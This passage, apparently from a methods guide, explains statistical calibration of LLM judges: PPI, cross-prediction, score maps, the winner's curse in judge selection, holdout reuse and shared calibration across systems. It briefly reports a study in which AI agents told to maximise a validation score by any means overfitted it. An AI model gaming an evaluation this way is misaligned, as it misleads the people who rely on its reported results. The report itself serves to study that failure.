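The gap between the true and reported standard errors is enough to explain the lost coverage in all three trees, and bias plays little part. Because the unlimited tree matched its labels perfectly, the formula treated each of its 5,000 predictions as another human label. The reported standard error of 0.017 is therefore what 5,500 human labels would give.

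Cross-fitting restored the coverage, but the unlimited tree still overfitted and predicted poorly. Its cross-fitted estimate had a standard error of 0.061, compared with about 0.055 for the plain average of the 500 labels.

A fine-tuned language model is at the flexible end of this range, since it has enough parameters to memorise a few hundred labels. How much it memorises depends on how it is trained, and whoever runs the evaluation can't tell from the training labels alone how much this distorts the results.

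### Setting some labels aside

The simplest remedy is a single split.

1. Before anyone reads the labels, divide the labelled items at random into a training set and a measuring set.
2. Use the training set freely, to fine-tune, to rewrite the prompt or to fit a map.
3. Freeze the judge.
4. Run it on the measuring set and on the unlabelled outputs.
5. Compute PPI or PPI++ with the measuring set as the calibration set.

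The ordinary formulas then apply, because the judge is fixed before the measuring set is used. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) follows this pattern in comparing the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned judge with 24 billion parameters and a small probe attached to the unmodified judge. Both learned from the same 3,349 human labels, and the probe did better on 590 items that neither had used.

Splitting the labels between training and measurement reduces precision. In the running example, the untrained judge has a correlation of 0.62 with the human labels, and PPI++ with the best weight and all 200 labels has a standard error of 0.029. Training the judge on 100 of those labels would leave 100 for measurement. If the correlation stayed at 0.62, the standard error would rise to 0.040. To get back to 0.029, training would have to raise the correlation to 0.86.

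The evaluator can recover much of this loss. The training labels are still a random sample of human judgements, so their plain average is an unbiased estimate of system quality. This average is uncorrelated with the PPI estimate from the measuring set, because the measuring set corrects the judge's average error whatever the judge learned from the training labels. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a standard error of 0.031 even if training does not improve the judge, and training makes up the remaining loss once the correlation reaches 0.73.

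How many labels to use for training depends on how fast the judge improves. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) derives an allocation from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict how a model's error falls as its training set grows. The paper also changes the aim of fine-tuning to reducing the variance of the judge's errors, since the correction step removes their average anyway. If that variance falls in proportion to t^(−c), where t is the number of training labels, and the scored set is very large, the best share of labels to use for training is c/(1 + c), or 20% when c = 1/4. The share is smaller if some of the error would remain no matter how many labels the judge was trained on.

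Splitting the labels also makes the result partly arbitrary, because a different random split would give a different judge and a different estimate. Anyone who tries several splits and keeps the result they like best has used the measurement labels to choose among them, which the split was meant to prevent.

### Cross-prediction

The cross-prediction method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every label for both training and measurement. It trains several judges and measures each one's error on labels that judge has not seen.

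1. Divide the m labelled items at random into K equal folds, typically ten.
2. For each fold j, train a judge f_j on all the labels outside that fold.
3. Have every judge score all the unlabelled outputs, and average the scores over outputs and judges.
4. Have each judge score its own left-out fold, and subtract these scores from the human labels.
5. Average the differences over all m labelled items and add the result to the average from step 3.

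As a formula,

θ̂ = (1/K) × Σ_j (mean of f_j, unlabelled items) + (1/m) × Σ_j Σ_(i in fold j) (Y_i − f_j(i)).

With 200 labels and ten folds, each of the ten judges is trained on 180 labels. Each label is used to train nine judges and to measure the error of the tenth.

The estimate is unbiased for any training method. Judge f_j has never seen fold j, so its average score there is the same as on the unlabelled outputs, apart from chance. Subtracting one from the other cancels the judge's scores and leaves the average human label. This holds for each judge, and so for the average of all of them. The memorising judge would average 0.70 on the left-out items, where the human labels average 0.60, so the correction would be −0.10 and the estimate 0.60.

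The interval is harder to justify than the estimate. With ten folds, any two judges share eight of the nine folds that trained them, so the m differences are not independent. Zrnic and Candès deal with this by comparing each trained judge with an imaginary average judge, whose score for an output is the mean over many judges trained on separate sets of labels. Their condition, called stability, requires the differences between a trained judge and the average judge to become nearly constant across outputs as the number of labels grows. A constant difference does no harm because the correction removes it. If the condition holds, the variance in large samples is

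Var(average judge's score)/n + Var(average judge's score − Y)/m.

This is the usual PPI formula with the average judge in place of a fixed one. The average judge doesn't need to be accurate, but Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that stability is hard to verify for complex models. A language model may not be stable enough if its verdicts change noticeably when a few training examples or the random seed change. The stability condition also becomes stricter as the number of folds grows, so leaving out one label at a time is riskier than using ten folds.

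Nobody can observe the average judge, so Zrnic and Candès approximate it with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a random sample of m − m/K labels and train a new judge on it, which they do 30 times in their simulations. They estimate the first variance from the mean of these judges' scores on the unlabelled outputs. For the second, they compare each judge's scores with the labels left out of its sample and pool the differences.

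Cross-prediction was tested on deforestation in the Amazon, using 3,192 locations with labels from field visits and predictions based on satellite images. Each of 100 trials kept 319, 638 or 957 labels, hid the rest, and estimated the share of locations that had lost forest. The "judge" was an existing model of forest cover, tuned with gradient-boosted trees. Cross-prediction used ten folds. The comparison method, PPI with a single split, tuned the model on a tenth of the labels and measured its error on the other nine tenths.

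The cross-prediction intervals were narrower than both the single-split PPI intervals and the human-only ones, and their coverage was close to the 90% target. Their endpoints also varied less from trial to trial than those of either alternative, by about a fifth to a quarter with 319 labels. However, the single split was a weak baseline, since it had only 32 labels for tuning in the smallest setting, and a more even split might have done better. The coverage figures are also rough because they come from 100 trials.

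In the same test, Zrnic and Candès also tried the shortcut that this section warns against. They trained one model on all the labels, measured its error on those labels, and calculated the interval as if the model were independent of the labels. The intervals became narrower and their coverage fell below target. The loss of coverage was moderate and shrank as the number of labels grew, as one would expect from a model that could not memorise all the labels.

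Cross-prediction improves on using the human labels alone only if the trained judge is reasonably good, because it gives the judge's scores full weight, as plain PPI does. In simulations with 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled items, Zrnic and Candès varied how well the available features predicted the outcome. When the features were useless, the lower end of the interval had a standard deviation of 0.27 with cross-prediction, 0.38 with half the labels set aside for training, and 0.21 with the human labels alone. When the features predicted the outcome perfectly, the figures were 0.06, 0.10 and 0.21. Cross-prediction did better than the even split throughout.

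The main obstacle for a fine-tuned judge is the amount of computation. Ten folds and 30 bootstrap samples mean 40 rounds of training, and all 40 judges must score the unlabelled outputs. Zrnic and Candès's closest analogue to fine-tuning a judge was retraining every layer of an image network to recognise spiral galaxies. They used three folds and at least 10,000 labels, and again got narrower intervals than either alternative. Few evaluations have that many labels. A team that can run only one or two rounds of fine-tuning is better off with a single split.

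### Maps from judge score to human score

Fitting a map takes much less compute, because the judge scores each output once and the evaluator refits only the map. Chen and colleagues describe PPI, PPI++ and the method of Ji and colleagues as versions of one estimator with increasingly flexible maps. PPI uses the judge's score unchanged, PPI++ rescales it, and Ji and colleagues learn a curve.

Their method, recalibrated PPI, divides the labels into three folds. It uses the first for a rough initial estimate, the second to fit the map, and the third to set a weight on the mapped scores and compute the estimate. The folds then rotate roles, and the final result is the average of the three estimates. For a plain mean, the initial estimate makes no difference because it shifts all the mapped scores equally and the shift cancels. Someone with few labels can use more folds, so that a larger share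 of the labels goes to fitting the map.

Ji and colleagues estimate the weight on the same fold as the final estimate because the weight enters the formula so simply that its error is easy to control. The map needs its own fold because an overfitted map behaves differently on labelled and unlabelled items. In large samples, the result is never less precise than the human-only estimate, even if the map is wrong, provided that the fitted map approaches a fixed curve as the sample grows. If that curve is the true relation between judge score and human label, no other PPI-type estimator based on the same scores is more precise. With 200 labels, though, each weight would be estimated from only about 67 of them, so the small-sample problems of an estimated weight would return.

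As with the efficient estimator, any gain over PPI++ comes from graded scores. In one application, GPT-5.4 nano read reviews of 10,000 American wines and rated each wine from 1 to 5, while the human tasters had used a scale from 80 to 100. Most of the reviews were favourable, so the model's ratings bunched near the top. Estimating how strongly ratings rise with price, with an interval length of 0.35, took 2,457 human ratings when used alone, 2,389 with PPI++ and 1,875 with recalibrated PPI. The reduction relative to PPI++ was smaller in other applications, for example about 5% to 6% for toxicity scores of online comments. These targets were regression coefficients, so the reduction could differ for a system's average score.

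Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply a similar idea to language models. They use isotonic regression to map judge scores to labels, optionally after fitting a spline to the judge's score and the response's length, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. They then use the efficient estimator of Chen and colleagues with one change. They still score every item with a map fitted to all the labels, but they compute the error on each labelled item with a map fitted without that item's fold.

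The correction therefore measures the error of maps slightly different from the one that scores the items. Cross-prediction is exactly unbiased because it uses the same judges to score the items and to measure the error. The discrepancy here should be small when leaving out a fold barely changes the map.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five system versions' answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the experiment tests the statistics of the correction but not agreement with human raters.

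They compared three ways of calculating a 95% interval. The first treats the fitted map as known. The second adds a jackknife, which refits the map leaving out one fold of labels at a time and measures how much the estimate moves. The third uses the corrected estimator above and a bootstrap that refits the map for each of 2,000 resampled data sets.

| Responses per system | Labelled share | Coverage, map treated as known | Coverage, jackknife | Coverage, corrected estimator and bootstrap |
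|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21% | 85% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 35% | 83% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 99% |

Confidence intervals built from the raw judge scores had 0% coverage. Intervals that treated the calibration map as known were not much better, because they left out uncertainty about the map, which made up about 90% of the variance with 1,000 responses and 5% of them labelled. Increasing the number of responses to 2,500 with the same share labelled didn't help, because the uncertainty these intervals included shrank along with the uncertainty they left out.

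The jackknife includes the missing variance but leaves a bias in the average of the mapped scores. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this bias to fitting the map on some of the same items that it then scores. Their last method changes both the estimator and the variance calculation, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The figures come from 50 random repetitions, which are enough to clearly establish the difference between 21% and 95% but too few to distinguish 93% from 97% with confidence.

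A score map also needs a representative calibration set, because the average quality of outputs with a given judge score depends on the system's quality as well as on the judge's errors. Landesberg and Narayan showed this with pairs of chatbot answers in which one side won about 51% of the time. When they changed the win rate in the calibration set to 30% or 70%, the mapped estimate was 14 points too low or too high, respectively, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within a point of the truth on average. When the win rates matched, the map's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

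### Prompts and pasted examples

Cross-fitting requires repeating the training from scratch on different labels, which a person writing a prompt can't do. After reading all 200 labels and seeing where the judge went wrong, the writer can't forget 20 of them and write the prompt they would have written from the other 180. Nor can anyone calculate how much the editing has shrunk the measured error, because that depends on the prompts the writer would have produced from other labels. A few wording changes probably fit the labels much less closely than fine-tuning does, but none of the experiments above tested a hand-written prompt.

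The easiest protection is to label the calibration set last. The team develops the judge's prompt on a small pilot set, freezes it, and then draws a random sample of outputs for people to label. If the labels already exist, splitting them once into a set for developing the prompt and a set for measuring gives the same protection, as long as the person writing the prompt never sees the measuring set. If the team edits the prompt again because of results on the measuring set, those labels become training labels and the team needs new ones.

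Cross-fitting becomes possible again when a program writes or selects the judge's prompts from labelled examples. Researchers can run the program once per fold, like any other training procedure, without adjusting the resulting prompts by hand.

Two people can also do a two-fold version by hand. Each writes a prompt from one half of the labels without seeing the other half. The evaluator then computes a PPI estimate for each prompt on the half its writer did not see, and averages the two estimates. Two writers may produce quite different judges, which makes the stability condition hard to defend. A cautious alternative is to use the average of the two standard errors as the standard error of the combined estimate, since the true value cannot be larger than that average.

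Even if the developer removes the pasted examples from the calibration set, the way they were chosen can bias the estimate. Removing eight of 200 items widens the interval by only 2%, but developers usually pick instructive examples, often cases that the judge got wrong. In the running example, the judge wrongly accepts about 24 of the 200 labelled outputs and wrongly rejects about 12, so its acceptance rate is six points too high. If the developer takes eight of the wrongly accepted outputs as examples, the remaining 192 contain 16 wrong acceptances and 12 wrong rejections, and the measured excess falls to two points. Unless the examples improve the judge, four points of bias remain in the estimate. The developer can avoid this by first setting aside a random batch and choosing examples only from that batch.

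## Reporting the judge's accuracy and choosing between judges

A team with 200 human labels will usually publish the judge's accuracy next to the system's score. Both numbers are sound if the team chose the judge in advance, even though they come from the same labels. But if the team used those labels to choose the judge, the judge's reported accuracy is too high, and some of that error carries over into the corrected system score.

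### A judge fixed in advance

Agreement is the share of labelled outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. In the made-up draw, the judge accepted 113 correct outputs and rejected 52 incorrect ones, so agreement is 165/200, or 82.5%. Agreement over the whole population is θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·q0, which is 82% in the running example. Because the calibration set is a random sample and the judge does not depend on it, the ordinary standard error applies, which is 2.7 points here. Averaging the same labels to estimate θ changes neither the judge nor the sample, so it does not harm the estimates of agreement, sensitivity and specificity.

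Agreement does tend to move with the human mean, though. For one output, let A be 1 if the judge matches the human label Y and 0 otherwise. The product A·Y is 1 only when the output is correct and the judge accepts it, which has probability θ·q1. The covariance is therefore

θ·q1 − θ × [θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·q0] = θ(1 − θ)(q1 − q0),

and for averages over the calibration set it is θ(1 − θ)(q1 − q0)/m. In the running example this is 0.24 × 0.2/200 = 0.00024, a correlation of about 0.26. The judge is better at recognising correct outputs than incorrect ones, so a batch with five points too many correct outputs raises its expected agreement by one point. In the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, agreement equals the human mean, and an evaluator who publishes both has published one number twice.

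Each interval still has 95% coverage, and both contain their true values at the same time at least 90% of the time. But when a high system score and high agreement come from the same batch, neither is evidence for the other, because a lucky batch can raise both. Publishing q̂1 and q̂0 with their counts avoids this problem, since their errors are uncorrelated with the error in the human mean.

The two rates are also better than agreement for choosing a judge. On a system that is right 90% of the time, the running example's judge would agree with people on 88% of outputs, and a judge that accepts everything would agree on 90%. Choosing by agreement would favor the second judge, which is useless and has a J of 0, over the first, which has a J of 0.6.

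### Choosing the best of 20 judges

Suppose someone tests 20 judges on 100 labelled outputs and keeps the one that agrees most often with the labels, and that every judge's true agreement rate is 80%. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or four percentage points. The highest of 20 independent measurements is on average almost 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so the chosen judge would appear to agree about 87% of the time. An ordinary 95% interval around its measured rate would contain the true 80% only about 38% of the time.

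The same calculation applies to 20 prompts for one model or 20 cut-offs for one score, except that their errors are far from independent. All the candidates grade the same 100 outputs, and some outputs are hard for all of them. If the batch contains few hard outputs, every candidate's score rises, but none gains an advantage. Only luck that differs between candidates makes the winner's score optimistic on average. If the correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the excess is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ).

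| Candidates, all with true agreement of 80% | Winner's score, independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| 20 | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| 100 | 89% | 87% | 84% |

When a judge is chosen for its accuracy on a set of human labels, its accuracy on those labels tends to exceed its true accuracy. Choosing among neighbouring cut-offs is fairly harmless because they give the same verdict on most outputs. Choosing among twenty models from different developers is riskier. The excess is also smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because it doesn't need much luck to win. Four times as many labels would halve the excess.

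A Rogan–Gladen correction inherits the optimism. Let every judge have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, so that J is 0.6. If their errors are independent, the winner's two rates both look like 0.87 on average, and the estimated J is 0.74. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the judge accepts 74% of the unlabelled outputs, and the correction gives

(0.74 + 0.87 − 1)/0.74 = 0.82,

eight points below the truth. The evaluator believes the judge to be better than it is and corrects its score too little. For this kind of judge the error always pulls the estimate towards 50%, so a system with θ = 0.6 loses only two points. PPI would put the better system at 84%. With an error correlation of 0.8 between the judges, Rogan–Gladen would give about 86%.

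The stated uncertainty also shrinks. With θ = 0.6 and a very large scored set, the Rogan–Gladen standard error would be 6.7 points for a judge fixed in advance, but using the winning judge's overoptimistic rates reduces it to 4.5 points.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, for question-answering prompts. They used two search programs to propose prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law parts of MMLU-Pro. They then picked the best prompt on a separate pool of questions and reported its score on that same pool. On average, this score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search program.

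Part of that gap is real rather than optimism, because the reference describes a rule that picks among the shortlisted prompts at random and barely favours the better ones. A ten-point advantage raises a prompt's weight by only about 10%. Another method in the same tests gives a closer comparison. It picked the winner on half of the questions, scored it on the other half and averaged over ten splits. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those of the winner on the full pool, though part of this difference may also come from choosing with fewer questions.

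### Successive versions of a judge

Teams usually develop a judge by testing a prompt, looking at its score, revising it and testing it again on the same labels. Each version then depends on how earlier versions did on those labels, which can inflate the judge's measured accuracy much more than choosing once from 20 finished judges.

Combining judges can inflate measured agreement more than choosing the best one, as an artificial case shows. If 100 judges guess at random and each is measured on the same 100 labels, the best will agree with about 63% of them. Suppose the verdicts of every judge that scored below 50% are then reversed. The judges now agree with the labels about 54% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 100 agrees about 79% of the time. On new outputs, the vote is right half the time. Both procedures use the same 100 scores, but the vote combines the chance agreement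 of all the judges, while selection uses only that of the best one.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual corrections for multiple tests fail when the candidates depend on earlier results, because there is no fixed list to count. If someone fixes the list without looking at the test labels, the correction is easy. For 20 judges, a 95% interval then needs 3.0 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so the winner at 87% gets about ±10 points instead of ±6.6.

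One of their solutions is to count the possible histories instead. If the developer has received k bits of feedback from the labels, there are at most 2^k histories, and each leads to one next version. For any single history, the next version does not depend on the labels, so an ordinary test of it is valid. If that test fails with probability β, the chance that it fails for at least one history is at most 2^k × β, so the guarantee is stronger when the developer has received less feedback.

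Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, builds on a related idea from privacy research. (A holdout is a set of labels reserved for testing.) The developer works freely on a training set and submits each candidate to the algorithm, which compares the candidate's average results on the training set and the holdout. If the results are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ, the developer receives a value with random noise added. The number of candidates the holdout can validate grows exponentially with its size, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often.

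These guarantees need more labels than most judge evaluations have. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) analyses a scheme in which the developer learns only whether each new version beats the best so far. With 5,000 test items, up to 50 versions and up to seven improvements, its 95% bound on the error in the measured score is 2.4 points for the first version and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 200 labels, 20 versions and at most five improvements, the same formula gives 11.5 points for the first version and 18 for the fifth improvement. The ordinary interval for a fixed judge with 82% agreement on 200 labels is about ±5 points.

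A stricter scheme has the same limit. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reveal only whether a new version is adopted or rejected, and divide a 5% error budget over every possible history of decisions. Suppose a team with 100 labels submits one new judge per round, allots half of the budget to the adoption test, and finds that the old and new judges differ on 20 outputs. In the first round, the new judge must be right on at least 16 of the 20 to be adopted. By the tenth round, after three adoptions, even 20 out of 20 would not be enough.

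Overfitting in practice is usually milder than the worst case. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, always tested on the same 2,000 items. Adopting the best-looking change each time led to about 390 adoptions over 30 runs, 75 of which did not improve the classifier on new data. Yet the final classifier's measured improvement was only 0.43 points above its true improvement of 7.0 points. The stricter scheme made no false adoptions and ended with the same true improvement. If the 0.43-point gap is proportional to 1/√m, it would be about two points with m = 100 labels, though this is a rough extrapolation from a classifier of forest types to a judge.

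Bertran and colleagues think reuse does little harm when the successful strategy has a short description, because a short description can include few of the peculiarities of the test items. They had AI agents develop models on eight tasks, and found that fresh agents could largely reproduce the results from instructions of 32 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words). They also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on new data, and short instructions did not reproduce those gains.

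By this reasoning, a judge prompt with three general grading rules should generalize better than one with a clause for every past disagreement. But the smallest validation sets in these tasks had 5,000 items, so the results provide little evidence about prompts tuned on 100 or 200 labels.

There is little direct evidence on judge prompts, but one study shows that a judge can agree with human labels much less outside the set used to tune its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) used 540 human labels to tune a prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rated how faithfully a text reported some given facts, and kept another 108 labels out of the tuning. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on the tuning labels and 0.350 on the held-out labels. Kimi K3, another model given the same final prompt, scored 0.712 and 0.711, respectively.

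Kochelka and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's drop to overfitting, which is plausible because they tuned the prompt with that model. Chance may have contributed, since exact agreement fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, about 1.3 standard errors if all the labels are independent. The choice of judge mattered for their research question of whether models report false facts less faithfully than true ones. DeepSeek's ratings showed a penalty for false facts of 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and Kimi's showed 0.05.

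### Labels that played no part in the choice

The simplest remedy is to choose the judge using some of the labels and report its accuracy on the rest. Splitting 100 labels in half removes the seven points of optimism in the example, but it raises the standard error from 4.0 to 5.7 points. Estimating accuracy to within ±5 points takes about 246 test labels for a judge that agrees with the human labels 80% of the time. In practice, test sets can be much smaller. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 20 annotated samples and tested on ten. Its average alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but on one criterion, completeness, this meant only a drop from seven disagreements to five.

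The evaluator should take the Rogan–Gladen or PPI correction from the test labels too, but the human-only estimate can still use all the labels.

When labels keep arriving, each new one can be used to test the judge before it is used to revise it. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, ran a judge on a stream of 500 turns from customer-service conversations and revised its prompt up to six times, using only turns it had already scored. The judge's error on each new turn therefore fairly measures the version then in use.

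Their default rule for choosing the next prompt, however, compares candidates on the records used to train the current version, which gives that version an advantage.

Nested cross-validation is an alternative when labels are too scarce for a separate test portion.

1. Divide the labels at random into, say, five outer folds.
2. Set one fold aside and make the whole choice on the other four, including any cut-off. If that choice itself involves fitting, use a second round of cross-validation inside those four folds.
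3. Score the winner on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each fold and average the five results.

If the 20 judges are equally good, the average is 80%, apart from chance variation. The method takes little extra work when the judges are already finished, because each judge scores every labelled output once and the rest is arithmetic on a table of 20 columns. It doesn't help if someone wrote the judges' prompts after reading all the labels.

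The five rounds may pick different winners, so the result describes the procedure of choosing the best of 20 on about 80 labels. Xu and colleagues also distinguish the score of one observed winner from the performance expected if the whole selection were repeated. Near-ties make the uncertainty hard to calculate, because a few labels can change the winner. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, coverage fell to 89.8% when the procedure always picked the top candidate, and was 93.7% to 96.0% when it spread its choice smoothly over the candidates. But a team that will deploy a single judge may have little use for an estimate that averages over several.

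### Folds that keep one input's outputs together

Cross-validation can still leak information if several labelled outputs come from the same input. Two summaries of one article share its difficulty and much of its wording. If one is in the training folds and the other in the test fold, a flexible method can match the two by their wording and reuse the training summary's label. Keeping all outputs from the same input in the same fold prevents this.

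Jangra and de Wynter (2026) handle this well in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, an October study of 32 automatic metrics. They collected texts in ten languages that models had rewritten in the style of another text. Each source text had two rewritten versions, and three people rated each version on four qualities, such as style and factual accuracy. They then measured how well individual metrics and combinations of metrics predicted the human ratings. They split the data into five folds by source text, so that both versions of a text stayed in the same fold, and repeated the split five times. They fitted every score map and prediction model on the training folds alone.

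Their measure of a metric's quality is based on its average prediction error. A metric scores 0 if it predicts no better than the average rating, and 1 if its error is as small as a single annotator's against the consensus of the other two. On style, the combination of all metrics scored 0.78, while the best single metrics scored 0.43.

Jangra and de Wynter did not nest one choice, the kind of prediction model. They compared 16 kinds on the same folds that later produced the results, and kept the best, a method that averages many randomised decision trees. The resulting optimism is probably small, because they chose once for all 40 combinations of language and quality, and the runner-up was close behind (average ranks of 2.4 and 2.9).

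However, they compared prediction models using all 32 metrics as inputs, so the winning model may suit the combination better than it suits a single metric. That could explain some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.43. Choosing the model within each set of training folds, separately for single metrics and combinations, would have settled this.

Repeating the division five times makes the result depend less on one random split, but it adds no labels. These tests had only about 100 source texts per language, so the standard error should reflect that number instead of the 25 test folds.

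### Metric scores from the whole test set

Before LLM judges became common, researchers chose between automatic metrics mainly by comparing each metric's ranking of systems with the human ranking. People would label perhaps 100 outputs from each system, and researchers would average both the human and the metric scores over those outputs. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, objected that developers who use a metric run it on the whole test set. They proposed averaging the metric's scores over the whole test set when assessing the metric too, while still averaging the human scores over the labelled subset.

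They tried this on two collections of news summaries, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25. People had judged 100 summaries per system. Computing the metrics on all 11,490 test articles reduced the variance of their system scores by about 99%. The confidence intervals for the correlation between metric and human rankings also narrowed, by 51% on average for SummEval and 16% for REALSumm. The human rankings, still based on 100 summaries per system, became the main source of uncertainty.

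The change also reduces the overlap between the articles used for the human and metric averages. When both averages come from the same 100 articles, a system that happens to do well on those articles gets a higher score from people and from any metric that partly tracks human judgement. This can make the two rankings look more alike than they would on separate articles. When the metric is averaged over the whole test set, the labelled articles make up less than 1% of its average, so this effect almost disappears. But random error in the old metric scores weakened the correlation, so theory alone doesn't predict whether the old figures were too high or too low.

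The correlations also fell sharply when Deutsch and colleagues counted only pairs of systems with similar metric scores, which they did because new systems usually improve on old ones by small amounts. For BERTScore, which compares texts by their meaning, the rank correlation on SummEval fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, it fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0 on REALSumm when the scores differed by at most half a point, which was about the average improvement reported in the papers they surveyed. The figures are uncertain, because the closest fifth of the SummEval pairs is only 24 pairs, but they show that a metric can rank a wide range of systems fairly well and still be almost no help in choosing between two similar ones.

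## Comparing systems that share one calibration set

Developers often care less about how good a system is than about whether it beats another one. If people have labelled only one system's outputs, developers can still use those labels to correct the judge's scores for both systems. This makes the comparison more precise if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. If it doesn't, the estimated difference can be several times too large or favour the wrong system.

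### What cancels in the difference

With shared error rates, the difference between two Rogan–Gladen estimates is

θ̂A − θ̂B = (p̂A + q̂0 − 1)/Ĵ − (p̂B + q̂0 − 1)/Ĵ = (p̂A − p̂B)/Ĵ.

The separate specificity term cancels, so the labels affect the comparison only through Ĵ.

Suppose system A is right 65% of the time and system B 60%, and the running example's judge has the same error rates on both. The judge accepts 69% of A's outputs and 66% of B's, and dividing the 3-point difference by J = 0.6 recovers the true difference of 5 points. Both systems answer the same 1,000 inputs, and the 200 human labels come from an earlier batch of A's outputs. Suppose also that the human labels for the two systems' answers to the same input have a correlation of 0.5, and that the judge's errors on the two answers are independent.

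The corrected scores then have standard errors of 4.9 points for A and 5.1 for B. Treating them as independent gives the difference a standard error of 7.1 points, or an interval of ±14. But their errors have a correlation of 0.80, mostly because both scores use the same q̂1 and q̂0. If the labelled batch makes the judge look too lenient, both corrected scores come out too low, and most of that error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Fiedler derives the variance that allows for this:

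Var(FA − FB)/(N × J²) + (pA − pB)² × [q0(1 − q0)/m0 + q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J⁴.

Here N is the number of inputs that both systems answered, and FA and FB are the judge's verdicts on the two answers. The first term is 0.00098 and the second is 0.00003, so the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval is ±6.2 points. The second term is small in a near-tie because an error in Ĵ only rescales a gap that is already small.

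For the average of the two scores, assuming independence instead understates the standard error, giving 3.6 points when the true value is 4.8.

The shared correction divides the difference between the two systems' scores by a positive number, so it always ranks them in the same order as the raw judge scores. In a near-tie, it also leaves the statistical significance almost unchanged. It corrects the size of the gap, but the human labels provide no evidence about which system is ahead.

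Using a more precise estimator for A alone can make the comparison less precise. PPI++ on A's own labels would reduce A's standard error from 4.9 points to 2.8. But B has no labels and still needs the Rogan–Gladen correction with borrowed rates, so less of the error would cancel when the two estimates are subtracted. The standard error of the difference would rise from 3.2 points to 4.6.

Nor can B simply borrow A's labels for PPI. The formula would be

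θ̂B = (mean human label for A) + λ × (p̂B − p̂A).

In the example, this averages 0.65 − 0.03λ. Plain PPI, with λ = 1, estimates B at 62% and shrinks the gap from 5 points to 3. PPI++, with a weight of 0.64, estimates B at 63% and shrinks the gap to 2. Fiedler proves that only the Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/J, recovers B's true quality. Sharing the labels leads to the large weight, whichever formula the evaluator starts from.

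### The assumption behind borrowed error rates

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's sensitivity and specificity can carry over from one data set to another, because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. In their simulation, the share of correct outputs was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed. The PPI formula gives an error of 10 percentage points at either end of that range.

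Fiedler accepts this result but questions whether the assumption holds when the two data sets come from different systems. Even with the same judge and prompt, the judge must be as likely to accept a correct output from A as one from B, and as likely to accept an incorrect output from A as one from B. If A writes long, confident answers and B writes terse ones, a judge that rewards length will violate the assumption. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and prompt type could cause this problem. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and then combining the results, though this helps only with differences that someone has measured.

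Their own ranking test suggests that the assumption can fail. They ranked the six models from their Chatbot Arena test by win rate, and in 100 random splits Gemini 3 Flash's raw scores never produced the right order. The average rank correlation was 0.867, which for six models means that exactly one pair was in the wrong order every time. If the judge's error rates had been equal for all six, only chance could have made the raw order wrong, and that is less likely because even the two closest models were almost six points apart. Chance remains possible, because all the splits reuse the same votes.

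The corrected scores put the models in the right order in 37% of splits. Applying the same error rates to every model can't change their order, so this improvement must have come from estimating the rates separately for each model. Separate estimates are less precise, however. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, separate corrections estimated from 10% of the data lowered the share of correct rankings from 86% to 46%. With 40% of the data used for calibration, they raised it from 61% to 75%.

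In machine translation, too, the same metric score can correspond to different human scores for different systems. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) studied 15 Chinese-to-English systems using XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human judgements at the 2023 WMT competition. Translations with an XCOMET score of 0.7 had an average human score of −5.2 if they came from Lan-BridgeMT, the best system, and −10.2 if they came from NLLB-Greedy, the worst (zero means no errors). A single map from metric score to human score, fitted to all the systems, underestimated Lan-BridgeMT's human score by 0.8 points and overestimated NLLB-Greedy's by 2.0.

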